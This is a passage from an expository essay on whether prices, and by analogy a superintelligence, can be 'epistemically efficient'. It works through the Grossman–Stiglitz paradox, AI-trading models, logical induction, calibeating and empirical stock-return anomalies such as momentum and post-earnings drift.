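The price is more informative when information is cheaper or better, or when traders mind risk less and therefore bet more on what they know. As long as the cost of information, c, is above zero, the price's informativeness stays below 1, the level at which the price would reveal everything informed traders know.

### A worked example

Suppose that a = 1, that θ and ε each have variance 1, so that n = 1, and that supply has variance 0.03. If information costs c = 0.05, then

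informativeness = 1 − (e^0.1 − 1) = 1 − 0.105 = 0.895.

The fraction of informed traders, λ, follows from the formula for w. The noise in w has variance 0.03 / λ², which must be about 0.1175 for an informativeness of 0.895, so λ is about 0.51. If the cost of information halves, three quarters of the traders buy it, and the price leaves half as much of it unrevealed.

| Cost of information | Informed traders | Informativeness |
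|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 0.779 |
| 0.05 | 51% | 0.895 |
| 0.025 | 75% | 0.949 |

Above a cost of about 0.35, nobody buys the information. Below about 0.014, everybody does.

In the row for c = 0.05, suppose that θ is 1 above its average, which is good news, but supply is one standard deviation (0.17) higher than usual. The extra shares push the price down, and w is 0.66. An uninformed trader estimates from the price that θ is 0.59 above average. The informed traders know that her estimate is 0.41 too low. She can't tell whether it is too low or too high, because on other days with the same price θ is less than 0.59 above average.

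The price therefore leaves an error that informed traders can predict and uninformed traders can't. Leaving aside the risk premium, the market is, in Arbital's terms, efficient relative to the uninformed but not relative to the informed. Balvers (2001), in *Foundations of Asset Pricing*, similarly concludes that Fama's semi-strong form of efficiency should hold, but that prices reflect private information only in part. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites similar laboratory evidence from Page and Siemroth (2021), who studied 664 experimental markets and found that prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information.

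### More noise, same informativeness

The variance of supply doesn't appear in the formula for informativeness because the number of informed traders adjusts to offset it. Noisier supply would make prices less reliable if that number stayed the same, but it also makes θ harder to infer from the price, so more traders pay to learn it. In the example, raising the supply variance from 0.03 to 0.06 raises the informed fraction from 51 to 71 percent, and informativeness stays at 0.895.

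The two effects cancel exactly because the two groups must do equally well. This condition fixes how much an informed trader must know beyond what she could learn from the price, and that amount depends only on c and a. If noise widens the gap, more people pay for information until the gap returns to that amount. The cancellation fails only when everyone is already informed. In the example this happens once the supply variance passes about 0.12, and any further noise makes the price less informative.

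Better information can reduce the fraction of traders who are informed. Suppose the share's total risk is unchanged, but θ now accounts for ten times as much of it as ε. The price becomes more informative, at 0.989, but the informed fraction falls from 51 to 23 percent. Informed traders face less remaining risk, so they trade more heavily on θ, and fewer of them are needed to put it into the price.

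### Why the market needs some noise

As the noise shrinks, so does the informed fraction. At a supply variance of 0.0003, only 5 percent of traders in the example pay for information, yet the price's informativeness is still 0.895. With no noise at all, the model has no equilibrium. If any traders pay, the price reveals θ exactly, so each of them could stop paying and still learn θ from the price. If none pays, the price reveals nothing, and the information is worth (1/2) × ln 2, or about 0.35, to the first buyer but costs only 0.05, so someone would buy it.

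This argument depends on each trader taking the price as given, meaning she assumes it will be just as informative if she stops paying for information. That is reasonable when there are very many traders. Several later replies to the paradox begin by changing this assumption.

Grossman and Stiglitz think a real market would break down for lack of trade before its price revealed everything. People trade because they have different tastes, holdings or beliefs, and the model concentrates on beliefs. When nearly everyone is informed, or nearly everyone is uninformed, most traders have the same beliefs. Grossman and Stiglitz prove that trade between informed and uninformed traders approaches zero as information becomes very cheap, very expensive or very precise, or as the noise disappears. Because running a market costs money, a market with little trade may close.

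Opening new markets creates the same problem. Suppose someone creates a second security that pays 1 if the share does better than average and 0 otherwise. Under weak assumptions, uninformed traders can now work out θ from the two prices. This removes both the disagreement that made the new market worth opening and the reward for research. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that if opening markets cost nothing, there would never be an equilibrium.

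In this model the most informative markets are thin, which seems to conflict with the reason for comparing a superintelligence with *liquid* markets, where even small errors are worth finding. But the model also suggests that a market can be both liquid and informative if many people trade in it to raise cash or insure themselves. Their trades add noise to the price, which lets researchers profit from what they learn, so the market can support many researchers and still have an informative price. The price is then close to complete because information is cheap compared with what people can earn from it, but it still leaves out enough for the researchers to recover their costs.

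Grossman and Stiglitz said they wanted to redefine market efficiency rather than destroy it. Fama had noted that free information is sufficient for prices to reflect all information. Grossman and Stiglitz argued that it is also necessary, and that it is an unattractive condition because markets matter as a way of spreading knowledge only when knowledge is costly.

### Replies that change an assumption

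Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove their general conjectures, but they fully solved one example with normal distributions and constant risk aversion. Pálvölgyi and Venter (2015), in *Multiple Equilibria in Noisy Rational Expectations Economies*, show that even this example has other solutions. The equilibrium found in 1980 is the only one in which the price varies continuously. In others, the price jumps or crashes, and a small change in the market greatly changes what uninformed traders believe.

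Several economists have tried to remove the paradox. According to *Revealing information -- or not -- in a social network of traders* (2026), economists responded with models of strategic traders, who understand that their own decisions move the price. Muendler (2005), in *The Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, replaces the infinitely many investors with a finite number. He finds that some will pay for information even though the price reveals all of it, if their holdings are close to average and they can change how much they invest. But information reduces the extra return on the risky asset, so investors with unusual holdings are worse off.

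In Vives (2014), *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, the asset is worth different amounts to different traders. A trader's private information is then partly about her own valuation, so it is still worth buying as long as the valuations aren't too closely correlated. A master's thesis by Medeiros Sztutman (2017), *Informationally efficient markets under rational inattention*, offers another solution, in which investors divide up limited attention instead of paying a fixed price for a fact.

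*On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (Breugem, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the role of noise. Breugem argues that economists need noise traders only because they assume constant risk aversion, as Grossman and Stiglitz did. In his model an asset will pay either 1 or 0, and at least three groups of traders each have their own evidence about which. Separate pieces of evidence combine by adding log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the asset pays 1. Under constant risk aversion, a trader buys in proportion to the difference between her log-odds and the price's, so the market averages log-odds and the price reveals the combined evidence exactly. Most macroeconomists assume instead that people take larger risks as they get richer. Such traders buy roughly in proportion to the difference in *probabilities*, so the market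 roughly averages probabilities, which loses some of the evidence.

In one of his computed cases, two groups start out 88 percent confident that the asset will pay 1, while the third puts the chance at 12 percent. The pessimists' evidence exactly cancels that of one optimistic group, so the correct combined estimate is 88 percent, but the price settles at 0.79. Seeing the price, the pessimists raise their estimate to 67 percent, but no further, because they can't tell how strong the others' evidence is. Private evidence therefore keeps some value even when the asset's supply isn't random. The price fails to reflect about 9 percent of the variation in the combined evidence when traders are fairly tolerant of risk, and under 2 percent when they are much more cautious.

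Breugem marks the paper as preliminary and incomplete. He proves that some evidence is lost if traders ignore the price, but he relies on numerical solutions with three groups to show that some is still lost when traders learn from the price. A price that reveals everything is also an equilibrium in his model. He prefers the equilibrium that loses evidence because it is the limit of markets with less and less noise, but this depends on a continuity condition that he assumes.

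These papers disagree about whether noise is essential, and in some of their models prices reveal everything. But in all of them, research is worth buying only if it gives the buyer an advantage.

### Cheap analysis

Computers reduce c, and the formula seems to imply that prices then approach full information. In *What is the financial singularity, and will it ever happen?* (2015), the economist Robert Shiller considered the extreme case, a "financial singularity" in which computers have driven excess returns almost to zero and people can assume that every asset is correctly priced. Shiller found the Grossman–Stiglitz problem less compelling in such a world, because even a tiny excess return would be enough to keep the computers running.

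His answer fits the model, in which the reward for research has only to cover its cost. But it doesn't explain whom the computers would trade with, given that they would all believe much the same thing. One possible answer is in an example from his essay, which he uses to make a different point. A car engineer might sell car shares short to protect herself against a decline in her industry. The noise in the 1980 model represents trades like hers, made for reasons unrelated to the value of the shares.

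Shiller mainly objected that real markets are nowhere near this state. He thought that stories, including ones about new eras and conspiracies, drive prices, and that sensible investors have to account for the people who believe them. He expected human judgment to drive markets for the rest of his readers' lives.

Cheap analysis may also shift the expense to telling real patterns from accidental ones, as Simonian (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, a report for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. An investor who uses a language model to test 10,000 worthless signals at the usual 5 percent level will find about 500 that seem to work. If several investors trade on the same accidental pattern, they push prices away from value. Checking a signal properly takes new data, and the developer may update the language model before enough data arrives. Simonian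 thinks checking may then be closer to impossible than to expensive, so the equilibrium between its cost and its reward may not be well defined. His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure whether cheap analysis has made prices less accurate.

Earlier research on computerized trading has mixed results. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites Weller (2018), who found that algorithmic trading can reduce information gathering, and Dugast and Foucault (2025), who found that abundant data makes prices more informative.

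### Smarter traders, for better and worse prices

The conflict may arise because "informative" means different things to different observers. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) separates two kinds of knowledge that the 1980 model combines in θ. An investor who visits a supplier and learns that orders are strong has a new fact that no public record shows. An investor who uses a powerful AI system to find a pattern in public reports has no new fact, but trading on the pattern may also move the price.

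In Shimao's model all investors can read the same public history, each also has a private clue, and random supply hides the clues as before. Better AI lets an investor learn more from the public history, so her clue changes her forecast less and she trades less on it. But a better forecast also reduces her risk, which encourages her to trade more. Shimao proves that the first effect is larger when the AI is first deployed, if the private clues concern the same fact that drives the payoff. He then calculates how clearly the price separates private news from random trading. In one example this measure falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI arrives and to 2.07 after investors retrain their systems on the changed prices, a total drop of about 16 percent.

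Investors with weaker tools gain at the same time, because the price now reflects analysis that they could not have done themselves. In another numerical example, as advanced AI spreads, the new information that someone with advanced tools can get from prices falls by about 13 percent, while the information that a less capable observer can get from them rises by about 36 percent.

Shimao also trained neural networks to forecast and trade in a simulated market, and measured how much seeing the current price improved the dividend forecasts of two outside observers. As more traders used the larger networks, the benefit of seeing the price rose by 12.4 percent for the observer with the weaker model and fell by 6.8 percent for the one with the stronger model. The gain from switching to the larger network fell by 44 percent, from 0.0213 to 0.0119 in the model's units. These figures are averages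 over three training runs, after six rounds of retraining. Some of the networks' behavior kept changing when they trained on fresh data, so the results may differ from where the market would settle.

The gain falls by the same logic as in the 1980 paradox. Shimao shows that, with normal distributions and correct forecasts, extra computing power is worth the amount it reveals about the payoff beyond what the price and the investor's own signal already reveal, divided by her risk aversion. Grossman and Stiglitz's condition for c has the same form, with θ in place of the computation. Investors can therefore free ride on the analysis of public data, just as they can on the gathering of private information, because competitors who have already done the analysis put part of it into the price, where anyone can read it.

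Shimao's two tests outside simulated markets support parts of this. The first used 58,807 cases to test forecasts of companies' quarterly earnings. Adding the share price, the company's market value and its latest monthly return reduced squared error by 0.60 percent for a simple forecasting model and 0.14 percent for a richer one. The price data helped the weaker model more, but neither improved much, and the test doesn't show that AI trading had changed the prices. In the second, two OpenAI models forecast earnings in 50 cases, using public data and a made-up private estimate. The newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, responded to the estimate about 6 percent less than GPT-5.2 when it could also see past returns. This fits the idea that better analysis reduces the use of private information, but the models weren't trading, and other differences between them may have affected the result.

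### One mind instead of a market

Grossman and Stiglitz and the economists who responded to them wrote about traders. Applying the model to a single superintelligence is an inference that none of them makes. The paradox depends on two separate conditions. Information costs something, and the people who pay for it can't keep it to themselves, because their trades reveal it.

The second condition doesn't apply to a single mind. A superintelligence that works out θ can use the answer in its own plans and loses nothing if other people learn it from what it does, so it needs neither trading profits to pay for the work nor random selling to hide the result. In the example without noise, the market had no equilibrium because the value of information dropped from 0.35 to nothing once anybody bought it. A mind acting alone would pay 0.05 and keep the 0.35 gain. The Grossman–Stiglitz argument therefore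 doesn't show that a superintelligence must leave errors of the kind that reward researchers in a market.

The loss of private information in Shimao's result wouldn't occur either. A single mind with better analysis of public information would also give a private clue less weight, but that weight would be correct, and no random trading would obscure the clue's effect on the estimate. The other half of his result does seem to carry over, in that the people least able to do the analysis themselves would learn the most from a superintelligence's published estimate.

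The free-rider problem could return if there were many such systems, each with its own budget and able to read the others' estimates. Each might then leave the expensive research to the rest.

The first condition still holds, because data and computation take resources that a superintelligence could use elsewhere. In *Informational and allocative efficiency in financial markets with costly information*, traders can buy an imperfect signal about an asset, and in equilibrium each buys it only if the remaining uncertainty is high enough. This suggests that a superintelligence would stop investigating a question once another signal was worth less than the resources needed to get it.

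The bell-curve example from the argument about predictors shows how much foreseeable error this would leave. An AI with n signals has an average squared error of 1 / (n + 1). Suppose it loses 1 for each unit of squared error and pays 0.01 for each signal. The ninth signal reduces the average squared error by 1/90, or about 0.011, so the AI buys it. The tenth would reduce it by 1/110, or about 0.009, so the AI stops at nine. The man in that example, who has a reading of 3 that the AI lacks, can then foresee an error of 0.16 in the AI's estimate.

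By its own standards, the AI would be right to turn down the man's reading at a price of 0.01, because it can't know beforehand that the reading is unusual. The man does know, and to him the correction is worth at least 0.16², or 0.026. If signals became a hundred times cheaper, the AI would buy 99 of them, and the error he could foresee would shrink to a tenth of its size.

This would be a true exception to epistemic efficiency, though probably a narrow one. The person must already have the fact, like the woman who has counted her spoons, so that only the AI would have to spend resources to get it. Someone who has only thought about the question for an afternoon has much less reason to expect an error in the AI's prediction, since a superintelligence could presumably repeat that thinking with very little computation.

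This calculation also depends on how much an error matters to the AI, so an error that matters a great deal to a person but hardly at all to the AI might remain, even if it were easy to remove.

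## Formal models of a forecaster that cannot be exploited

The predictor that gave 2,147,483,647 only a 5 percent chance of being prime had all the evidence it needed, but it had not worked out what its knowledge implied. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic. A person whose probabilities obeyed the theory would be at least as sure of a consequence as of what it follows from, and so would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

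In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe a good forecaster that has not finished reasoning, and they define it as a market. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

### A reasoner made of prices

In this market, every mathematical sentence is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices, so a reasoner who gives a sentence a 30 percent chance must buy or sell shares in it at 30 cents. The reasoner publishes new prices every day. A slow but reliable process settles which sentences are true, for example by listing, on day n, every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

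A trader is a computer program that reads the prices and places orders. Garrabrant and colleagues allow only programs whose running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵, a common rough standard for feasible computation. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible profits grow without limit. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader exploits it, and a reasoner that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

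Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 10, the trader would have spent $5 by then. Every later share would cost 50 cents and be worth $1. The trader could never lose more than $5, and its profit would grow by 50 cents a day, so these prices fail the criterion.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, spending $5. If a proof then appears that at least one of the two is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if neither sentence can ever be proved on its own.

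### How to build one

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable reasoner and prove that it meets the criterion. It pairs every possible program with every polynomial time limit and stops any program that exceeds its limit. The resulting list includes every polynomial-time trader, and on day n the reasoner runs the first n of them. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks any order that could push a copy's losses past its budget. Then it combines all the copies into one "trading firm", in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 1 / 2^(k+b).

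Finally, the reasoner chooses the day's prices so that the firm can gain almost nothing. Any set of prices can be adjusted by raising the price of whatever the firm would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and neither trade can make a profit. The reasoner searches for prices close enough to these that the firm gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n.

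This step requires traders to change their orders smoothly as prices change. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. A trader that moves smoothly from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither.

The firm's gains over all days total less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any trader could exploit the prices, one of its budgeted copies could too, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit. The other copies, at their small weights, can lose at most $2 in total, so the firm's profit would also be unlimited. Since the firm's profit is less than $1, no trader can exploit the prices.

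The same arithmetic limits what each trader can make, but the limits can be very large. Trader k with budget b makes less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars from day k onwards, which is about $6.3 million for the twentieth trader with a budget of $1.

These traders exist only as calculations inside the reasoner, which runs them whether or not they make money, so the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox doesn't arise. A single mind can contain the kind of competition that corrects prices in a market. For example, some trader on the list would bet correctly on the alternating machine, so the reasoner wouldn't have to wait for an outsider to correct it. But the reasoner needs enough computation to run all the traders it protects itself against.

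### An example with digits of π

About one in ten digits of π seems to be a 7. Let sentence n state that the digit at a certain position is a 7, where the position grows so fast with n that nobody can calculate the digit by day n. Suppose no polynomial-time trader can pick out a group of these sentences in which the share of true ones differs from 10 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of sentence n on day n then approaches 10 cents as n grows.

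If the price kept returning to 15 cents, a trader could sell one share at that price, wait for the slow process to settle the sentence, and then sell another. After 1,000 sales it would have received $150 and paid out about $100. Its profit would grow without limit, and it would never have more than one unsettled share at risk. If the price kept returning to 5 cents, a trader could profit in the same way by buying.

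At 10 cents, every price is still wrong by either 10 or 90 cents, since each sentence is either true or false. A trader with enough computing power to calculate the digits could buy the true sentences and sell the false ones. It would earn, on average,

0.1 × $0.90 + 0.9 × $0.10 = $0.18

per sentence. The same prices are therefore efficient relative to the polynomial-time traders but not relative to this one.

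Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that the polynomial limit on the traders is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit gives a less capable reasoner that runs faster.

### What follows from the criterion

If no trader can exploit the prices, each price eventually settles down, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. The reasoner also learns patterns before anyone proves them. If an efficient program generates only true sentences, their prices approach $1, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones.

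If exactly one of several sentences must be true, their prices come to add up to $1 over time. Researchers also look for this kind of consistency in language models' forecasts. The reasoner's current estimates also come to match what it expects to estimate later. This is an approximate version of the law of iterated expectations for a reasoner with limited computing power.

The result closest to Yudkowsky's definition of epistemic efficiency concerns bias. It applies to any infinite group of sentences picked by an efficiently computable rule, which may depend on the prices, such as "all those priced above 50 cents". The difference between the group's average price and the fraction of its sentences that are true tends to zero if it converges. If the reasoner learns whether each sentence in the group is true before it has to price the next, the difference always tends to zero. Calibration is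 a special case, in which all the sentences in the group have about the same price, such as 80 cents.

The condition about settling down matters when many sentences are true or false together. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a remote digit of π determines whether a whole block is true. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents. But if a block of a billion sentences turns out to be true, the reasoner will have given each of them only a 50 percent chance. Its calibration will look very poor, although no efficient trader could have predicted the block. A poor record on closely related questions is therefore weak evidence that anybody could have foreseen the errors.

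### What does not follow

All these guarantees concern the long run. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and leave prices on the other days unchanged, and the reasoner would still meet the criterion.

No computable formula can bound how long errors will last, either. Suppose one gave, for every sentence and every price below $1, a day after which the sentence must stay above that price if it is provable. A program could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the sentence's price against the formula. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so it would eventually be too low after one of the given days. Logicians have shown that no program can decide provability for every sentence.

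Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. It doesn't use its computing power efficiently or choose which questions are worth thinking about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do and doesn't estimate how much computation a given task would take. We therefore can't use the theory to estimate how much computing power an AI would need before people could no longer foresee its errors.

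### Beating a forecaster with its own record

Researchers can test an actual forecaster more directly, using only its past forecasts and what happened. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) explains how. It starts from the Brier score, the mean squared error of probability forecasts, which is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part measures how far each forecast is from the observed frequency of the event on days with that forecast, and the refinement part measures how much the outcomes vary among those days.

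Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on 50 days and a 20 percent chance on another 50. It rains on 20 of the 70-percent days and 10 of the 20-percent days.

| Forecast | Rain frequency | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| All days | 30% | 0.045 | 0.20 | 0.245 |

A rival who replaced every 70 percent forecast with 40 percent would score 0.20. She can do this in hindsight without knowing anything about the weather. Doing it as the days go by is harder, because she doesn't yet know how often it will rain on 70-percent days.

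Foster and Hart solve it with a simple rule. When the forecaster says 70 percent, the rival announces how often it has rained on previous days when he said 70 percent. They prove that after t days her score exceeds the refinement part of his by at most N × (ln t + 1) / t, where N is the number of different forecasts he uses, here 2. If the proportions in the table continued, this bound would fall to 0.045 after about 300 days, and from then on her score would be no worse than his. After 10,000 days her score would exceed the refinement part by at most about 0.002. The proof makes no assumptions about the weather, so it holds even if an opponent chooses the weather and the forecasts to defeat her.

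The calibration part therefore measures how much of a forecaster's error an observer could remove without expertise, and it shows the direction of the error. In the example, anyone who keeps records could foresee that his 70 percent forecasts would be too high, so he is not efficient relative to them.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be inefficient. If it rains every other day and he always says 50 percent, he is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, but anyone who notices the pattern can score 0. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. So good calibration, though necessary for efficiency, is poor evidence of expertise.

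The rival's own forecasts may be miscalibrated, so another person could beat her in the same way. Foster and Hart prevent this with a second procedure that is calibrated and chooses its forecasts partly at random. They also show how to beat several forecasters at once.

### From forecasts to choices

Most people use forecasts to make decisions, and the same error can harm one person but not another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on days when it rains only 40 percent of the time. If carrying an umbrella costs a man 5 and getting wet costs him 10, he takes it when the chance of rain is above 50 percent. He therefore carries it on all of these days, at a cost of 5 a day, when leaving it at home would have cost him only 4 a day on average. If getting wet cost him 20, he would be right to carry it at either 40 or 70 percent, so the error would not harm him.

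A person's regret is the average amount he loses by acting on the forecasts as stated instead of making the best fixed response to each forecast. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that calibrated forecasts leave no regret in the long run for anyone who acts on them, whatever his costs, as long as these are bounded. A rival who removes the calibration part of a forecaster's Brier score may not do as well under a different measure of error. She can guarantee that she does by sorting days by her own forecasts as well as the original forecaster's.

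The man in the umbrella case finds out whether it rained no matter what he chose, but someone who turns down a job doesn't find out how it would have gone. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to decisions like the one about the job. For each choice in a sequence, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then sees the reward for that option only. The traders are replaced by *hypotheses*, which are rules that recommend an option and promise a reward.

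The theory requires two things of the agent. First, its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards from those tests fall short of its predictions by a growing total. Both requirements are necessary. For example, an agent could meet the first alone by choosing badly and predicting bad results.

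Suppose the agent chooses between a remote binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1, and a known sum, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. No efficient rule predicts the digits. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly that payoff, so the promise always holds. The agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the known sum. Other hypotheses recommend the digit and promise slightly under 0.5, and the digit pays more than that on average. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 when the sum is 0.3, and 0.6 when the sum is 0.6. Since the agent can't overestimate, it must earn 0.55 on average. Always taking the digit earns 0.5, and always taking the known sum earns 0.45, so the agent has to learn to switch between them.

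Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent with limited computing power can meet these demands. The result resembles instrumental efficiency, because no rule in the class can keep recommending something better and be right. But the agent considers only the immediate reward from each choice, not its effect on later ones. It also learns by repeated trial. A superintelligence planning something that can be attempted only once could not test a rival plan this way, and the theory does not show how well it would choose.

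The theory also shows that an observer can wrongly conclude that an agent missed a better choice. Suppose an agent can choose either a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If the agent takes the 0.5, the other option was set to pay 1, but the agent would have received 0 by choosing it. An observer therefore has to ask what the agent would have received by choosing differently. The same problem arises when agents predict each other.

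### Who counts as "you"

These models define efficiency relative to a set of methods instead of an observer, as in "efficient relative to you." For a logical inductor, the set consists of trading programs that run in polynomial time. In Foster and Hart's model, the rival's method is to keep a record of one forecaster. Anyone who claims that an AI's errors are foreseeable can then name the method that predicts them, and researchers can test it.

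Garrabrant and colleagues construct a reasoner and prove that it meets their criterion, whereas the argument posted under Arbital's article relied on the word "definitionally". Their proof shows that a reasoner can be efficient, in the long run, relative to every method in a very large class. Their reasoner needs more computing power than the methods it guards against, which fits the idea of a superintelligence facing people. Whether training produces anything similar is a separate question, since the construction lists every possible trader and no developer builds AI systems that way.

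The mathematics also guarantees less than Yudkowsky claims. His claim covers each particular estimate, such as the one about the Sun's hydrogen, whereas a logical inductor may get any single estimate wrong, even in a way a child could point out. If somebody turned the child's objection into a rule, such as "its counts of light particles are too low", and the rule kept working on sentences that could be checked, the prices would eventually correct for the bias. Nobody could say in advance how many mistakes the inductor would make first.

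Logical induction also leaves out most of what people know, because it deals with facts that a reasoner could work out by thinking. If a woman has counted her spoons, no amount of computing power would make the model efficient relative to her on the question of how many she has.

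## Statistical studies of share returns and of investors

A logical inductor is efficient relative to a list of programs that its designers chose in advance. Nobody can list the methods that real investors use, so economists study past results. Some search decades of prices for a rule that would have made money, and others look for investors who did make money. Both need to know how much an investor could have expected to make without any special foresight, because shares rise on average.

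### What counts as a normal return

Suppose a share will be worth either $130 or $90 a year from now, with equal probability, so its average future value is $110. A savings account pays 4 percent. An investor who didn't mind risk would pay $110 / 1.04, or about $105.77. Most people do mind, partly because shares tend to do badly in recessions, when people also lose jobs and customers. If they want 10 percent a year for holding the share, they will pay only $100. Everyone can then know that the price will rise by 10 percent on average without anyone beating the market. The 6 percentage points above the savings rate are the risk premium.

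A plain estimate includes no discount for risk. Someone asked only what the share will be worth next year should answer $110, and a superintelligence estimating how much hydrogen is in the Sun has no reason to lower its number to allow for risk. Anyone who knows that investors are cautious can predict that the $100 price is too low as a forecast, but the same gap in an AI's estimate would be an error.

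Economists can't observe the premium, so they work it out from a theory. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* uses the best-known one, the Capital Asset Pricing Model, which makes a share's expected premium proportional to its beta, a measure of how strongly the share moves with the whole market. If a safe investment returns 4 percent a year and the market's premium is 6 percent, a share with a beta of 1.5 should return 4 + 1.5 × 6 = 13 percent a year. Suppose that shares of this kind have returned 15 percent a year for forty years. The returns alone don't show whether the market has underpriced the shares or they carry a risk that beta misses.

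Every test of efficiency is also a test of the model of normal returns. Fama acknowledged this *joint hypothesis problem* in his 1970 survey. The problem is serious for small gains that build up over years. It matters much less over short periods, because the difference between a normal return of 10 percent a year and one of 13 percent is only a quarter of a percentage point a month.

### Momentum

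One simple trading rule that has survived many tests is to buy shares that have recently gone up. In *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers*, Jegadeesh and Titman (1993) ranked shares on two American exchanges each month by their return over the previous six months. They tested buying the top tenth, selling short the bottom tenth, and holding both positions for six months. From 1965 to 1989 the winners returned 1.74 percent a month and the losers 0.79 percent, a difference of 0.95 percentage points. They tried 32 versions with different periods, and all of them made money on average, 31 by a statistically significant amount.

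Beta doesn't explain the profit, since the losers had a slightly higher beta (1.36) than the winners (1.28). After allowing 0.5 percent for the cost of each trade, Jegadeesh and Titman still found a risk-adjusted return of 9.29 percent a year. But the strategy made money in only 67 percent of months, and it lost about 7 percent in an average January, when past losers tend to recover.

The portfolio earned 9.5 percent over the first twelve months, then lost more than half of that gain over the next two years. On the days around earnings announcements, past winners likewise did better than past losers for the first seven months and worse for the next thirteen. Investors seem to respond slowly to news about a company and then, perhaps, overreact.

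Fama and Kenneth French conceded in 1996 that their own model of risk couldn't account for momentum. Kent Daniel and Tobias Moskowitz later showed in *Momentum Crashes* (2016) that between March and May 2009, as the market recovered from the financial crisis, past losers rose by 163 percent and past winners by 8 percent. Investors who had sold the losers short lost heavily. Part of the usual profit from momentum may be compensation for the risk of such losses, though nobody has shown that this risk explains all of it.

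### Cheap shares and earnings surprises

Value companies are those whose shares are cheap compared with the accounting value of their assets. In *The Cross-Section of Expected Stock Returns* (1992), Fama and French sorted American shares from 1963 to 1990 by the ratio of accounting value to share price. Average returns rose from 0.30 percent a month for the most expensive group to 1.83 percent for the cheapest.

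Fama and French's explanation is that cheap companies are often in trouble, so investors want higher returns for holding them. Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1994) argued instead that investors expect past growth to continue and so overpay for fashionable companies. They found little sign that value shares were riskier. More data has not settled the question. In *The Value Premium* (2021), Fama and French report a much lower premium in the second half of 1963–2019 than in the first, but monthly returns vary so much that, even with nearly three decades in each half, they can't rule out that the expected premium never changed.

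The slow response of share prices to earnings reports is harder to explain by risk. In 1968 Ray Ball and Philip Brown noticed that a company's share price keeps rising for weeks after it announces unexpectedly good profits, and keeps falling after bad ones. Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas (1989) measured this drift and found that, over the 60 trading days after the announcement, the companies with the best surprises beat those with the worst by about 4.2 percent. The reports were public, so this contradicts the semi-strong form of the EMH. According to Fink (2020), a review of the research on this drift, Fama himself called it the "granddaddy of underreaction events."

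In *Market Efficiency, Long-Term Returns, and Behavioral Finance*, Fama (1998) defended market efficiency by looking at all the anomalies together. He found that underreaction to events was about as common among them as overreaction, as chance would produce. He also writes in the abstract that many anomalies disappear with reasonable changes in technique.

Even if overreaction and underreaction are equally common, an observer who knows that prices always react too little to earnings and too much to some other kind of event can predict the direction of the error. So the even split is a defense of market efficiency only if the individual patterns are accidents that don't last. The drift in prices after earnings announcements lasted for decades, but Charles Martineau reports in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift* (2022) that it has disappeared since about 2006 for all but the smallest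 companies.

### Prices that move more than dividends

Robert Shiller (1981) tested the whole market without looking for a trading rule. A share's price should be a forecast of the value today of its future dividends. If m is a good forecast of X, the forecast error is unrelated to m, and so

Var(X) = Var(m) + Var(X − m).

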